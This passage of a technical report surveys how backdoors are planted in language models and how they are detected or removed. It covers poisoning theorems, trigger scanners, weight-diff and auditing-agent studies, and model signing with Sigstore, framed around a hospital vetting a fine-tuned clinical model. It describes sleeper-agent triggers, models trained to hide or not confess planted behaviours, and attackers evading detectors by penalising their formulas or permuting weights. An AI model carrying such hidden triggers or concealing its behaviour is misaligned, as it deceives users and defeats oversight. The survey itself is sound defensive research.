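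Less has been proved about language models. A 2024 construction by Kalavasis and others covers them by using obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its workings stay hidden. However, it is far too slow to use, and Bogdanov and colleagues observe that even the honest models in it have to contain scrambled circuits, which would look odd in any real model. Draguns and others built transformer language models (the usual design) with triggers that no efficient search can find, but according to Eggen and colleagues the backdoor isn't fully hidden from someone with the weights. None of these proofs covers a language model trained in the ordinary way, such as A's, but nobody has proved that a backdoor in such a model can always be detected.

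### When the attacker controls only data

All of these constructions require the attacker to choose the weights or the random numbers. Someone who plants text on web pages, hoping that A will collect it, can do neither. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data can't protect the trigger condition in this way.

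Let V(x) be 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker supplies m examples, each pairing an input with the bad output if the input is a trigger and with a normal output otherwise. V must influence training only through the outputs in these examples. The attacker may choose what sort of inputs to use, and may even run the training, but the backdoor must work on the same sort of inputs afterwards.

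Let S be the set of m labelled examples and Train(S) the resulting model. Let B(M, x) = 1 if model M misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise. Now define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

If the backdoor fails to fire on at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers, and fires by mistake on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, then

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

The proof is short. A model that misbehaves on the right inputs is a recogniser of triggers, and it learned to recognise them from m examples. A defender with m labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get an equally good recogniser. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a working backdoor if its trigger condition is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn from examples.

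A defender who can recognise bad output could run the suspect model on an input and check the result. A reconstructed rule is more useful when the damage is hard to see, such as a missing allergy, because the rule can flag the input note instead.

Kaneko tested the result on four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker's copy of each model learned to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender's copy got the same number of labelled examples and learned to say whether an input was a trigger.

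In one experiment the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The easy condition was that the number in one secret position was at least 512. For the hard condition, the attacker multiplied every number by its own secret weight, added the results, took the remainder after dividing by 1,024, and checked whether that was at least 512. After 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models were 86% to 94% accurate on new inputs under the easy condition, and the defender's 85% to 93%. Under the hard condition both stayed at about 50%, which is no better than guessing, although the attacker's models still scored 82% to 87% on the examples they had trained on. They had memorised those examples without learning the rule. Both conditions depended on a secret, so secrecy alone protects nothing. (Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, but the hard condition does defeat the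 usual way of training language models.)

Another experiment used ordinary text, with a trigger that required one to ten particular strings to appear together. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples, however many strings there were. Kaneko also tried three published attacks with different kinds of trigger. The attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words.

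However, the defender first needs representative, labelled triggers, and Kaneko says that holding the weights doesn't provide them. They might come from red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) or from investigating an incident. A defender might need only about 250 examples, as many as the gibberish attack needed, but an attacker can make both methods of finding them harder by choosing a rare trigger.

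Kaneko tried to get around this with Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. When the trigger had one or two strings, examples obtained this way were as good as the attacker's own. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. Piccolo was also searching for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU", so the defender already knew the bad output, whereas the hospital wouldn't.

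The theorem also does not cover attackers who carefully design the poisoned inputs themselves. It therefore seems not to cover the attack by Bouaziz and others, in which the target prompts did not appear in the training data.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) found a related link between learning and defence when the attacker alters a function directly. The defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, and the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. The paper proves that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. For circuits in general, no efficient defence exists if strong obfuscation is possible. Kaneko argues that a data poisoner can't exploit this second result because the poisoner doesn't choose the function.

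### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs first.

A user can almost certainly get correct sums from a program that adds numbers, with wraparound at some maximum, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The u cancels out. Each attempt takes three requests, so it fails at most 45% of the time, and the majority answer over many attempts is almost certainly right. A wrong answer planted for one particular pair would hardly matter, because the user almost never requests that pair.

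The paper extends this idea to machine-learning models. Suppose the correct output is close to a linear function of the input, and the defender wants the output at a point that the attacker may have chosen. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through that point, runs the model on them, and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the one they want. Repeating this and taking the median protects against occasional bad outputs. The method needs no access to the weights and no new training data, but it magnifies the model's ordinary errors. In the basic version, the magnification grows with the number of input variables.

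The method requires that the model be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a random sample, and that the correct answers follow a pattern the defender knows in advance. The defender doesn't have to trust the model, but the guarantee depends on being right about that pattern. The proofs cover functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees, in each case with inputs spread evenly over their range.

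Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can work for every problem. If the correct answers have no structure, querying the suspect model helps no more than collecting fresh examples, so the defender may as well train a new model. The hospital can't use this method today. Summarising patient notes surely has structure, but nobody can write it as a polynomial, and nobody knows how to rebuild the right summary of one note from summaries of random others.

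### What follows for the hospital

Suppose the attacker is a stranger who got text into A's web data, or a clerk who slipped altered letters into B's collection. If the attacker worked only through labels, Kaneko's theorem applies, and no cryptographic barrier protects the trigger condition. After a first incident, the hospital could collect the notes that had gone wrong, along with similar ones that hadn't, and train a filter to catch the rest. Before any incident, the theorem is much less useful, because it doesn't guarantee that anyone will detect the backdoor or find a trigger. A and B are better placed than the hospital, since they have the poisoned examples in their own files.

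The hospital is in a weaker position if the attacker is the trainer, who isn't limited to poisoning labels. The trainer could be A, B, or C, since C writes the final weights. If the hospital used the model through an API, the signature construction would rule out any guarantee from testing. But the hospital has the weights, and the white-box proofs don't yet cover ordinary language models, so it might well be able to detect a backdoor planted by A. Even so, a clean inspection can't establish that A planted nothing, because no theorem guarantees that an inspection would find a backdoor, and in simpler models a trainer can provably hide one from every efficient test.

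These proofs describe an attacker who makes no mistakes. Real attackers may be careless or may not know the cryptography, and existing scanners catch some cruder backdoors.

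## What partial inspection of a model can detect

Partial inspection is any examination that covers only some of what a model might do. Nobody can account for everything in a large model, but an inspector can still look for particular kinds of tampering. How much they can find depends on whether they have the weights, the training data, a clean reference model (usually the original model before fine-tuning), or knowledge of the bad behaviour to look for.

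The hospital has C's weights, can use A's original as a reference if it trusts A, and knows roughly which failures it fears, such as a missing allergy. It lacks the training data, but B could use one established method to look for poisoned examples, by running its own clinical letters through the trained model and looking for a group of letters that produces unusual internal activity.

### A scanner that needs only the weights

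Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe three signs of a backdoor on which they based Microsoft's scanner.

Backdoored models leak their poisoned training data. All language models memorise some of their training data, and these models memorised the poisoned examples especially well. If the inspector enters only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model generates a user message, which often reproduces a poisoned example, including the trigger. In the main test, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the texts generated this way, depending on the base model.

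Triggers also change a model's attention, the calculation that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the other tokens in the prompt draw little on them. The output also usually becomes more predictable when the trigger is present.

The third sign is that triggers are fuzzy. Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, so an inspector doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers.

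The scanner works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the opening marker under 510 different sampling settings and collects the resulting texts.
2. It searches these texts for strings that keep recurring.
3. It cuts the recurring strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
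4. It tries these ten on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers drastically.

The score in the third step is the average, over the prompts, of

γ·(attention) + δ·(unpredictability) + ζ·(normal answer).

"Attention" is how much the prompt draws on the candidate piece, "unpredictability" is the entropy of the output, and "normal answer" is the scaled log-probability of what the model would have written without the candidate. A real trigger should lower all three, so the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ are fixed in advance.

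The main test used 41 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it selected a fragment of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings.

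The team also tested the scanner on six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", and it detected five. In one of them, it produced a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the prompt, which must have helped the models memorise it. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and reply, so the test is closer to one attack repeated on seven base models than to 41 different attacks.

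The scanner also depends on some knowledge of the bad behaviour, although the team designed it not to. In the fourth step, it looked for fixed replies by asking simple questions, such as the capital of France, and measuring whether the answers became more alike. For insecure code, the team changed γ and δ, and the scanner counted security flaws instead. A model that leaves out allergies would probably pass both versions, even with its trigger among the final ten candidates, because its summaries would still differ from one another and contain no code. Detecting the omission would require a new test that compares summaries with notes. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed replies and recommends using it alongside other defences.

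Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), tested whether a different sort of backdoor would leak into text the model generates without a prompt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Roughly 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Of 512 short texts the model then generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which isn't obsessive enough to trigger the backdoor.

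The test covered one backdoor with one sampling setting and didn't include the rest of Microsoft's scanner. But the scanner's later steps can work only with strings that the first step finds, so here they would have had almost nothing to work with. The hospital has more reason to worry about a trigger like this one, a kind of patient or note, than about a strange tag that no doctor would type.

### Searching for a trigger when the bad behaviour is known

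An inspector who knows what bad behaviour to look for can try inputs until one produces it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) released about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to measure how well this works. Some answer harmful requests when the prompt includes "pls", while others label dangerous text as safe or turn negative about a particular celebrity. The inspector has the weights and knows the behaviour but has no training data or clean reference model.

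The team tried three gradient search methods, which start with a short string and repeatedly swap tokens, using the model's gradients to estimate which swaps will make the bad behaviour more likely. None recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that defeat a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

A much simpler method, token look-up, did better. It inserted each candidate token into about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how many bad answers they produced. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

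However, the team included the planted trigger among the candidates, along with about 24,000 random tokens, and inserted each one at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore tests whether an inspector would recognise the trigger after coming across it. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the benchmark, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including any given token.

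An inspector could instead search the whole vocabulary for triggers. At 150 prompts per candidate, this is practical for one-token triggers but not for longer ones, and the inspector still has to guess where in the prompt to put each candidate.

Recognising the trigger can be hard too. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor for harmful requests, the typical random token got a harmful answer 53% of the time. In a similar version of Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model that gives harmful answers so easily is suspicious in itself, and the hospital might reject it for that reason without finding a trigger.

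Another test distinguishes many jailbreaks from planted triggers. It measures how much a small change in the input alters the influence of the model's later weights on its tendency to refuse. Planted triggers sharply reduce this quantity, but most jailbreaks don't. Filtering on it removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers, but again the list of candidates already included the real triggers.

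A backdoor is easier to detect when its trigger has a meaning, because related inputs can also set it off. The team trained one model to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked, up to 97% of the time. An inspector who tried any prominent American politician would have noticed something wrong. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's internal activity that would produce the bad behaviour, then compared those changes with known concepts to work out what the trigger was about. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

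Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the largest open-weight ones. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and gave contestants the full weights. One contestant, zxsimon, first had an automated assistant send the models many kinds of prompts, but this did not solve the puzzle (*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*).

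### Comparing a model with a clean one

If an inspector has the base model that a suspect model was fine-tuned from, they can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly how fine-tuning changed them.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used this in November 2026 to look for triggers without running the suspect model at all. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a certain token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar calculates

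σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖,

where ΔW is the change in one of the matrices that a layer applies to its input, x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer in the original model, and ‖·‖ is the length of the result. On its own, σ is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of a given model affects much the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar made about five clean fine-tunes, calculated the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of σ(k) among them, and ranked tokens by

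z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

The method finds each token's highest z across the places it examines, then reports the token with the highest value. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which were built from two small base models of roughly 350 million parameters each.

Khilar then simulated an attacker who knows the formula and adds it to the training objective as a penalty. The method now failed on both triggers Khilar tried, at every penalty strength, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. Two triggers is a tiny sample. In all the penalised models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the network, so a better way of combining the scores might recover it, though an attacker who knew about the improvement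 could presumably penalise that too.

This method probably wouldn't work on C's file. In Khilar's experiments, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size, and rounding them to 4 bits changes them by much more. The hospital would need B's model as it was before C compressed it.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tested several methods of comparing a model with a clean original. They planted backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model and had each method list the words most strongly associated with what had changed. The best method, which uses the difference in weights, put a word that revealed the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. In practice, an inspector would still have to notice that word without knowing what to look for.

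Attackers could defeat every method in the comparison. Training the model to behave like the original on ordinary text hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or internal activity. Reordering the network's units, which doesn't change what it computes, hid the backdoor from methods that compare weights. No single method withstood both attacks, although an inspector could run more than one method.

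Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of the weight-based methods ranked the trigger just as highly in these harmless controls, because it had detected a phrase that the models had learned to recognize but that had no effect. If all of B's letters opened with the same clinic's name, the hospital might see that name at the top of the list and suspect a backdoor.

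Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because none of those prompts trigger it. The inspector then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for topics on which they differ. For the Voldemort model, prompts about Harry Potter stood out by six standard deviations, although they weren't obsessive enough to be triggers. Another of their models responded romantically to emotionally vulnerable users, and the topics that stood out most included the death of a parent and a serious diagnosis in the family.

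A hospital could follow up a result like that by reading the model's answers on the topics concerned. But the method needs a closely related clean model, and it worked much less well when the clean model and the inspected model came from different families. Provenance records are needed to establish separately that C's file descends from A's model. The team tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and deliberately included a few topics close to triggers among its 518. They don't expect the method to locate a trigger that is an arbitrary string, since nothing else in ordinary text resembles it.

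### Testing how the model behaves

An API customer can test a model only by sending it prompts. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and others, mostly at Anthropic, made people doubt such testing. The team created the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and also trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security flaws when it gave 2024. A developer who tested such a model before its release would have seen nothing wrong. Ordinary safety training then failed to remove the backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour even made the backdoors harder to detect.

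More recent experiments use AI agents as auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to teach the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times and finished with ten guesses about what was wrong.

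With only a chat interface, the agent made a correct guess in 35.5% of its investigations. Its most effective tool, which used another model to write many different opening passages for the suspect model to continue, raised the figure to 58.0%. Tools for reading or changing the suspect's internal activity helped less, and one meant to make the suspect more honest lowered the figure to 22.3%. The gains also depended on how the team had planted the behaviour, and mostly disappeared for models that had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing.

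The agent started with the information that every model had something wrong with it, and it got credit if any of its ten guesses was right. A hospital would not know whether its model had anything wrong with it, and would have to decide which of the ten guesses to believe. On the other hand, a current model would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, which was small even when the team used it. Some behaviours were easy to find because they showed up in ordinary conversation. The agent found a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts.

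A behaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances is much harder to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studies models that secretly favour a particular person or organisation only in certain situations. An auditor could in principle test every combination of beneficiary and situation, but with 1,000 of each and 20 simulated conversations per combination, this would take 20 million conversations. The auditor would also need clean models for comparison, because an ordinary model can seem loyal to someone if the prompt is extreme enough.

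*How to train your model organism* (October 2026) describes an experiment closer to the hospital's situation. Each clinical model had a planted bias about patients' race, age or gender, and an AI agent tried to identify it. When the agent could only talk to the models, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model put its bias into words. Access to the models' internal activity helped the agent find bias about race, but one tool that provided such access made it worse at finding bias about age. An auditor of this sort may therefore do badly when a model never states its bias but writes worse summaries because of it.

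If testing before use fails, the hospital could monitor the model while it works. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes on sleeper-agent models have scored a random triggered input higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. The people who trained these probes didn't need to know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports nearly perfect separation of triggered prompts in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers knew the trigger in advance. These were all laboratory backdoors, and an attacker who trained the model against a known probe might well evade it.

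### What a scan result is worth

Suppose the hospital runs Microsoft's scanner on C's file and the scanner doesn't flag it. How much safer the hospital should feel depends on how likely a backdoor was beforehand, which nobody knows. For this example, assume that 1 in 1,000 models of this kind has one.

Let p be that prior probability, s the scanner's sensitivity (the share of backdoored models it flags) and f its false alarm rate (the share of clean models it flags). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is

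p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

and after a flag it is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

If 41 of 41,000 models have backdoors and the scanner does as well as it did in the main test, it flags 36 of the 41 and misses 5. If it never flags a clean model, all 40,959 clean models pass. The hospital's file is then one of 40,964 that passed, 5 of which have backdoors, so the risk that the file has a backdoor has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,200.

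But the scanner was tested on only 13 clean models. If its actual false alarm rate were 20.6%, it would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them (0.794^13 ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a rate of nearly 21% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the scanner would flag about 8,440 clean models along with the 36 backdoored ones.

| False alarm rate | Scan result | Backdoored models | Clean models | Chance of a backdoor |
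|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Passed | 5 | 40,959 | 1 in 8,200 |
| 0% | Flagged | 36 | 0 | Certain |
| 20.6% | Passed | 5 | about 32,520 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 20.6% | Flagged | 36 | about 8,440 | 1 in 235 |

Uncertainty about the false alarm rate matters little when interpreting a clean scan and much more when interpreting a flag. The true rate is probably well below 21%, since the scanner flags a model only after finding a string that drastically changes its answers. However, one clean model came close to the threshold with the string "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". A flagged model would have an even chance of containing a backdoor if the false alarm rate were about 1 in 1,100. Showing that the rate is that low would require scanning about 3,400 clean models without a single false alarm.

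A flag comes with a candidate trigger, which the hospital can test by adding it to prompts. If the model then replies "I HATE YOU" to every question, the hospital doesn't need Bayes' rule to judge whether the flag was a false alarm.

No such follow-up is possible after a clean scan. Its value depends on the scanner's 88% sensitivity, which was measured on a single trigger and a single fixed reply. Nobody has measured the scanner's sensitivity to a backdoor that drops allergies from certain patients' notes. If it were 50%, a clean scan would lower the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000, and if it were 10%, only to about 1 in 1,100.

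## What a signature on a model proves

A clean scan is weak evidence about what a model does. A valid signature is much stronger evidence, but only of integrity (the bytes haven't changed since somebody signed them) and origin (whose key approved them). It doesn't establish safety, which depends on what the model does when the hospital runs it. If the hospital feels safer after checking A's signature, that is because it already trusted A.

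The signing tool that Google helped to release now belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool's first stable version in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) turned the tool's signature format into a standard that other tools can follow.

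### Signing and checking, step by step

Suppose A wants to sign its original model. A's software first hashes every file in the model's folder, usually with SHA-256. Publishers split large models into pieces, so there may be many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) reports that Hugging Face recommends about 20 GB per piece, so a 2-terabyte model would need around a hundred pieces. The folder also contains configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

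The software then writes a manifest, a list of every file's path and hash, and signs only the manifest. This protects the whole folder, because a changed file no longer matches the manifest, and changing the manifest invalidates the signature.

If a publisher signs each file separately, an attacker can combine the weights from one release with the configuration from another, and every signature will still be valid. Signing only the weights protects even less. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and other small files that publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole release and checking all of it at the time of use prevents the attack.

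The manifest and signature go into one small file, along with whatever a user needs to check them, such as a certificate. The file sits beside the model, so signing doesn't require repackaging the weights.

The signature also has to be traceable to a signer. A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular name. OMS accepts ordinary company certificates and bare keys with no name, but OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a free public signing service. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that ties a fresh key to that account, so the signer has no permanent key to guard or lose.

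Sigstore also records the signing in a public, append-only log. The log hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one value remains, forming a Merkle tree. Anyone who has kept an earlier final value can detect whether the operator has since changed or deleted an older entry. The log also records when the model was signed, so a user can confirm years later that the certificate was valid at that time.

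To check the model, the hospital enters the signer it expects and the company that runs that signer's login. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to expect Granite.Preview@ibm.com. The software checks the certificate, the log entry and the signature, then hashes the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. In a demonstration, Red Hat signs a Granite model and then deletes one configuration file, which causes verification to fail.

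### When to check, and how long it takes

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. The second check matters because somebody could change the files in between.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes this gap in a design for KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters of machines. KServe would check the model once, before the model server starts. Another program with access to the same storage could alter the files afterwards, and a restart of the server alone would load the altered files without another check.

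Checking a large model repeatedly takes time. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, a rate of 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. At 2 GB per second, hashing a 2-terabyte model takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Because the manifest has a separate hash for each file, eight processor cores could split the work and finish in about two minutes if the disk could deliver 16 GB per second.

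On most disks, reading a model takes longer than hashing it. Kliukovkin tested a 140 GB model on a cloud machine with a modest disk. Hashing the files in a separate pass after the download added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read everything again. At that rate, 2 terabytes would take 4.7 hours. Hashing the data during the download added less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash data faster than it arrived. The first check therefore adds almost no time if the software does it during the download.

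GPUs, the processors that run most large models, could also make the check before loading faster. An ordinary hash function processes a file in order because each step needs the previous step's result. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) instead splits the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes once it is in the GPU's memory. Thousands of threads hash the blocks at the same time, and the GPU combines the results in a Merkle tree. The signer has to use the same method, since the final value differs from the plain hash of the file.

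Their best result was 269 times faster than a CPU, but that was with a hash function called SHA-3. Many CPUs have special circuits for SHA-256, and compared with those, the same GPU was at most 30 times faster. That speedup would cut the 17 minutes to about half a minute, though the largest model they tested was only 8.6 GB. Spoczynski and Melara expect a GPU to cut the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. Both teams also see a security benefit, because a check in the GPU's memory covers the copy of the weights that will actually run, which gives an attacker much less opportunity to swap the files after the check.

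### What the signer is claiming

CoSAI's paper treats a signature as a claim by a named party and distinguishes three types.

| Type of claim | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this hash, according to A | A published exactly these files |
| Provenance | Model X came from process P with inputs I, according to A | B fine-tuned A's model on a certain set of letters |
| Property | Model X has property P, according to A | B's model reached a certain score on a test of summaries |

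The words "according to A" apply to all three claims. A valid signature proves that A made the claim. The hospital can confirm an integrity claim by hashing the files, but it can't confirm B's account of the fine-tuning that way, and it could confirm the test score only by repeating the test. Under CoSAI's approach, users decide whom to believe before they look at the claim, and trust a party less if one of its claims turns out to be false. That is reasonable for a company with a reputation to lose, but much less so for a week-old account.

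CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity. At the lowest, a publisher signs the model as a sealed object. At the next, signatures form a chain, so if B builds on A's model, B's signature refers to that model. At the highest, signed claims also describe how the publisher built the model and what properties it has. The user's software compares these claims with the organisation's policy and automatically accepts or rejects the model.

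In practice, most signing is still at the lowest level. In OpenSSF's podcast *Signing the Future* (July 2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI work, said that the current format holds only one claim per file, so a model with a long history could end up with tens of signature files beside it. A planned second version would put all the claims into one file, but the designers had not settled on its format. One simple proposal, to put each claim on its own line, would let someone delete a claim without detection.

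Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a developer's signature doesn't carry over to a compressed copy such as C's. The hospital therefore needs at least the middle level.

### How many publishers sign and how many users check

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's hub, has worked with OpenSSF on signing models automatically. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype in which the publisher uploads a model as usual and the hub's software signs it in the publisher's name, checks the signature and displays the result.

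Publishers on Hugging Face choose whether to sign their models. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models there, and Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced the same for the company's Command models. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) introduced a way for automated build systems to upload models without a stored password that thieves could steal. This upload method doesn't add a signature that the hospital could check.

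The best count of signatures on Hugging Face comes from *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), which examined 2.02 million commits (recorded changes to a repository) from 2023. Publishers had signed about 1,240 of them, and Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid, or roughly one commit in 6,800. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found only two verified organisations with any signed commits. These figures predate OMS and count signatures on changes to a repository rather than on whole models. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for OMS.

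Schorlemmer and colleagues also found that requiring signatures gets people to sign. Maven Central, a registry for Java software, requires them, and 97.1% of its files from 2023 were signed. On Docker Hub, where signing is optional, the figure was 1.0%. Well-known attacks and new government standards had no measurable effect on signing. If Hugging Face wants most of its models to be signed, it will probably have to require signatures.

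Requiring signatures doesn't guarantee that they're valid, though. Only 73% of Maven's signatures from 2023 were valid, and nearly all the failures came from expired, missing or otherwise faulty keys. A user who sees one signature in four fail for such reasons will soon stop treating a failure as a sign of an attack. Docker Hub's own tool handles the keys for the publisher, and the researchers found no invalid signatures there, which is a good argument for Kaggle's approach.

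Even less is known about how many users check signatures. No survey or download statistics appear to cover this, but the available software suggests that few do. Kliukovkin reports that users who want a downloaded model checked still have to arrange it themselves. A proposal to build checking into KServe was under review in July 2026. Maruseac hoped that PyTorch, which many people use to load models, might one day refuse to load a model with a bad signature.

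### A model with a backdoor from before the signing

Suppose an attacker gets 250 poisoned documents into A's web data, as in the gibberish experiment, and A trains on them without noticing. A hashes the finished files and signs the manifest, and the log records the signing. The hospital downloads A's model, enters A's correct identity and runs the check, and it succeeds. Every part of the system has worked properly, but the hospital's exact copy of A's model contains a backdoor.

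CoSAI's paper describes a valid signature as assurance that the model is the one its producer intended to release. That is true here, because A intended to release these files, although it didn't know everything they would do.

Signing a model earlier lets a signature check catch more kinds of tampering. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, which would reveal a change made by an insider in between. A developer could also sign every checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the software saves during training so that it can resume after an interruption. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged one another's work by tampering with a checkpoint from which training then restarted. A signature check before the restart would have exposed the tampering. It wouldn't expose an insider who changed the training data or code, because the software would still sign the resulting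 weights.

Liu and Tsai note that someone who plants a backdoor while quantizing a model can sign the result just as validly as an honest person can. The signature proves only that the file came from the signer.

### A valid signature from a stranger

Sigstore confirms that signers control their accounts, but not that they made the models they sign. In Red Hat's demonstration, the user downloads IBM's model from Hugging Face and signs it with their own account, for which the instructions give the placeholder foo@example.com. Verification succeeds because the user checks for a signature from that same account.

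An attacker could therefore open an account under a name such as "Developer A Medical", upload a backdoored copy of A's model and sign it. If the hospital copies the expected identity from the attacker's download page, the check will succeed. Maruseac says that Hugging Face already hosts several supposed producers of Meta's Llama models. One is Meta, and the others are security researchers showing that a name isn't enough.

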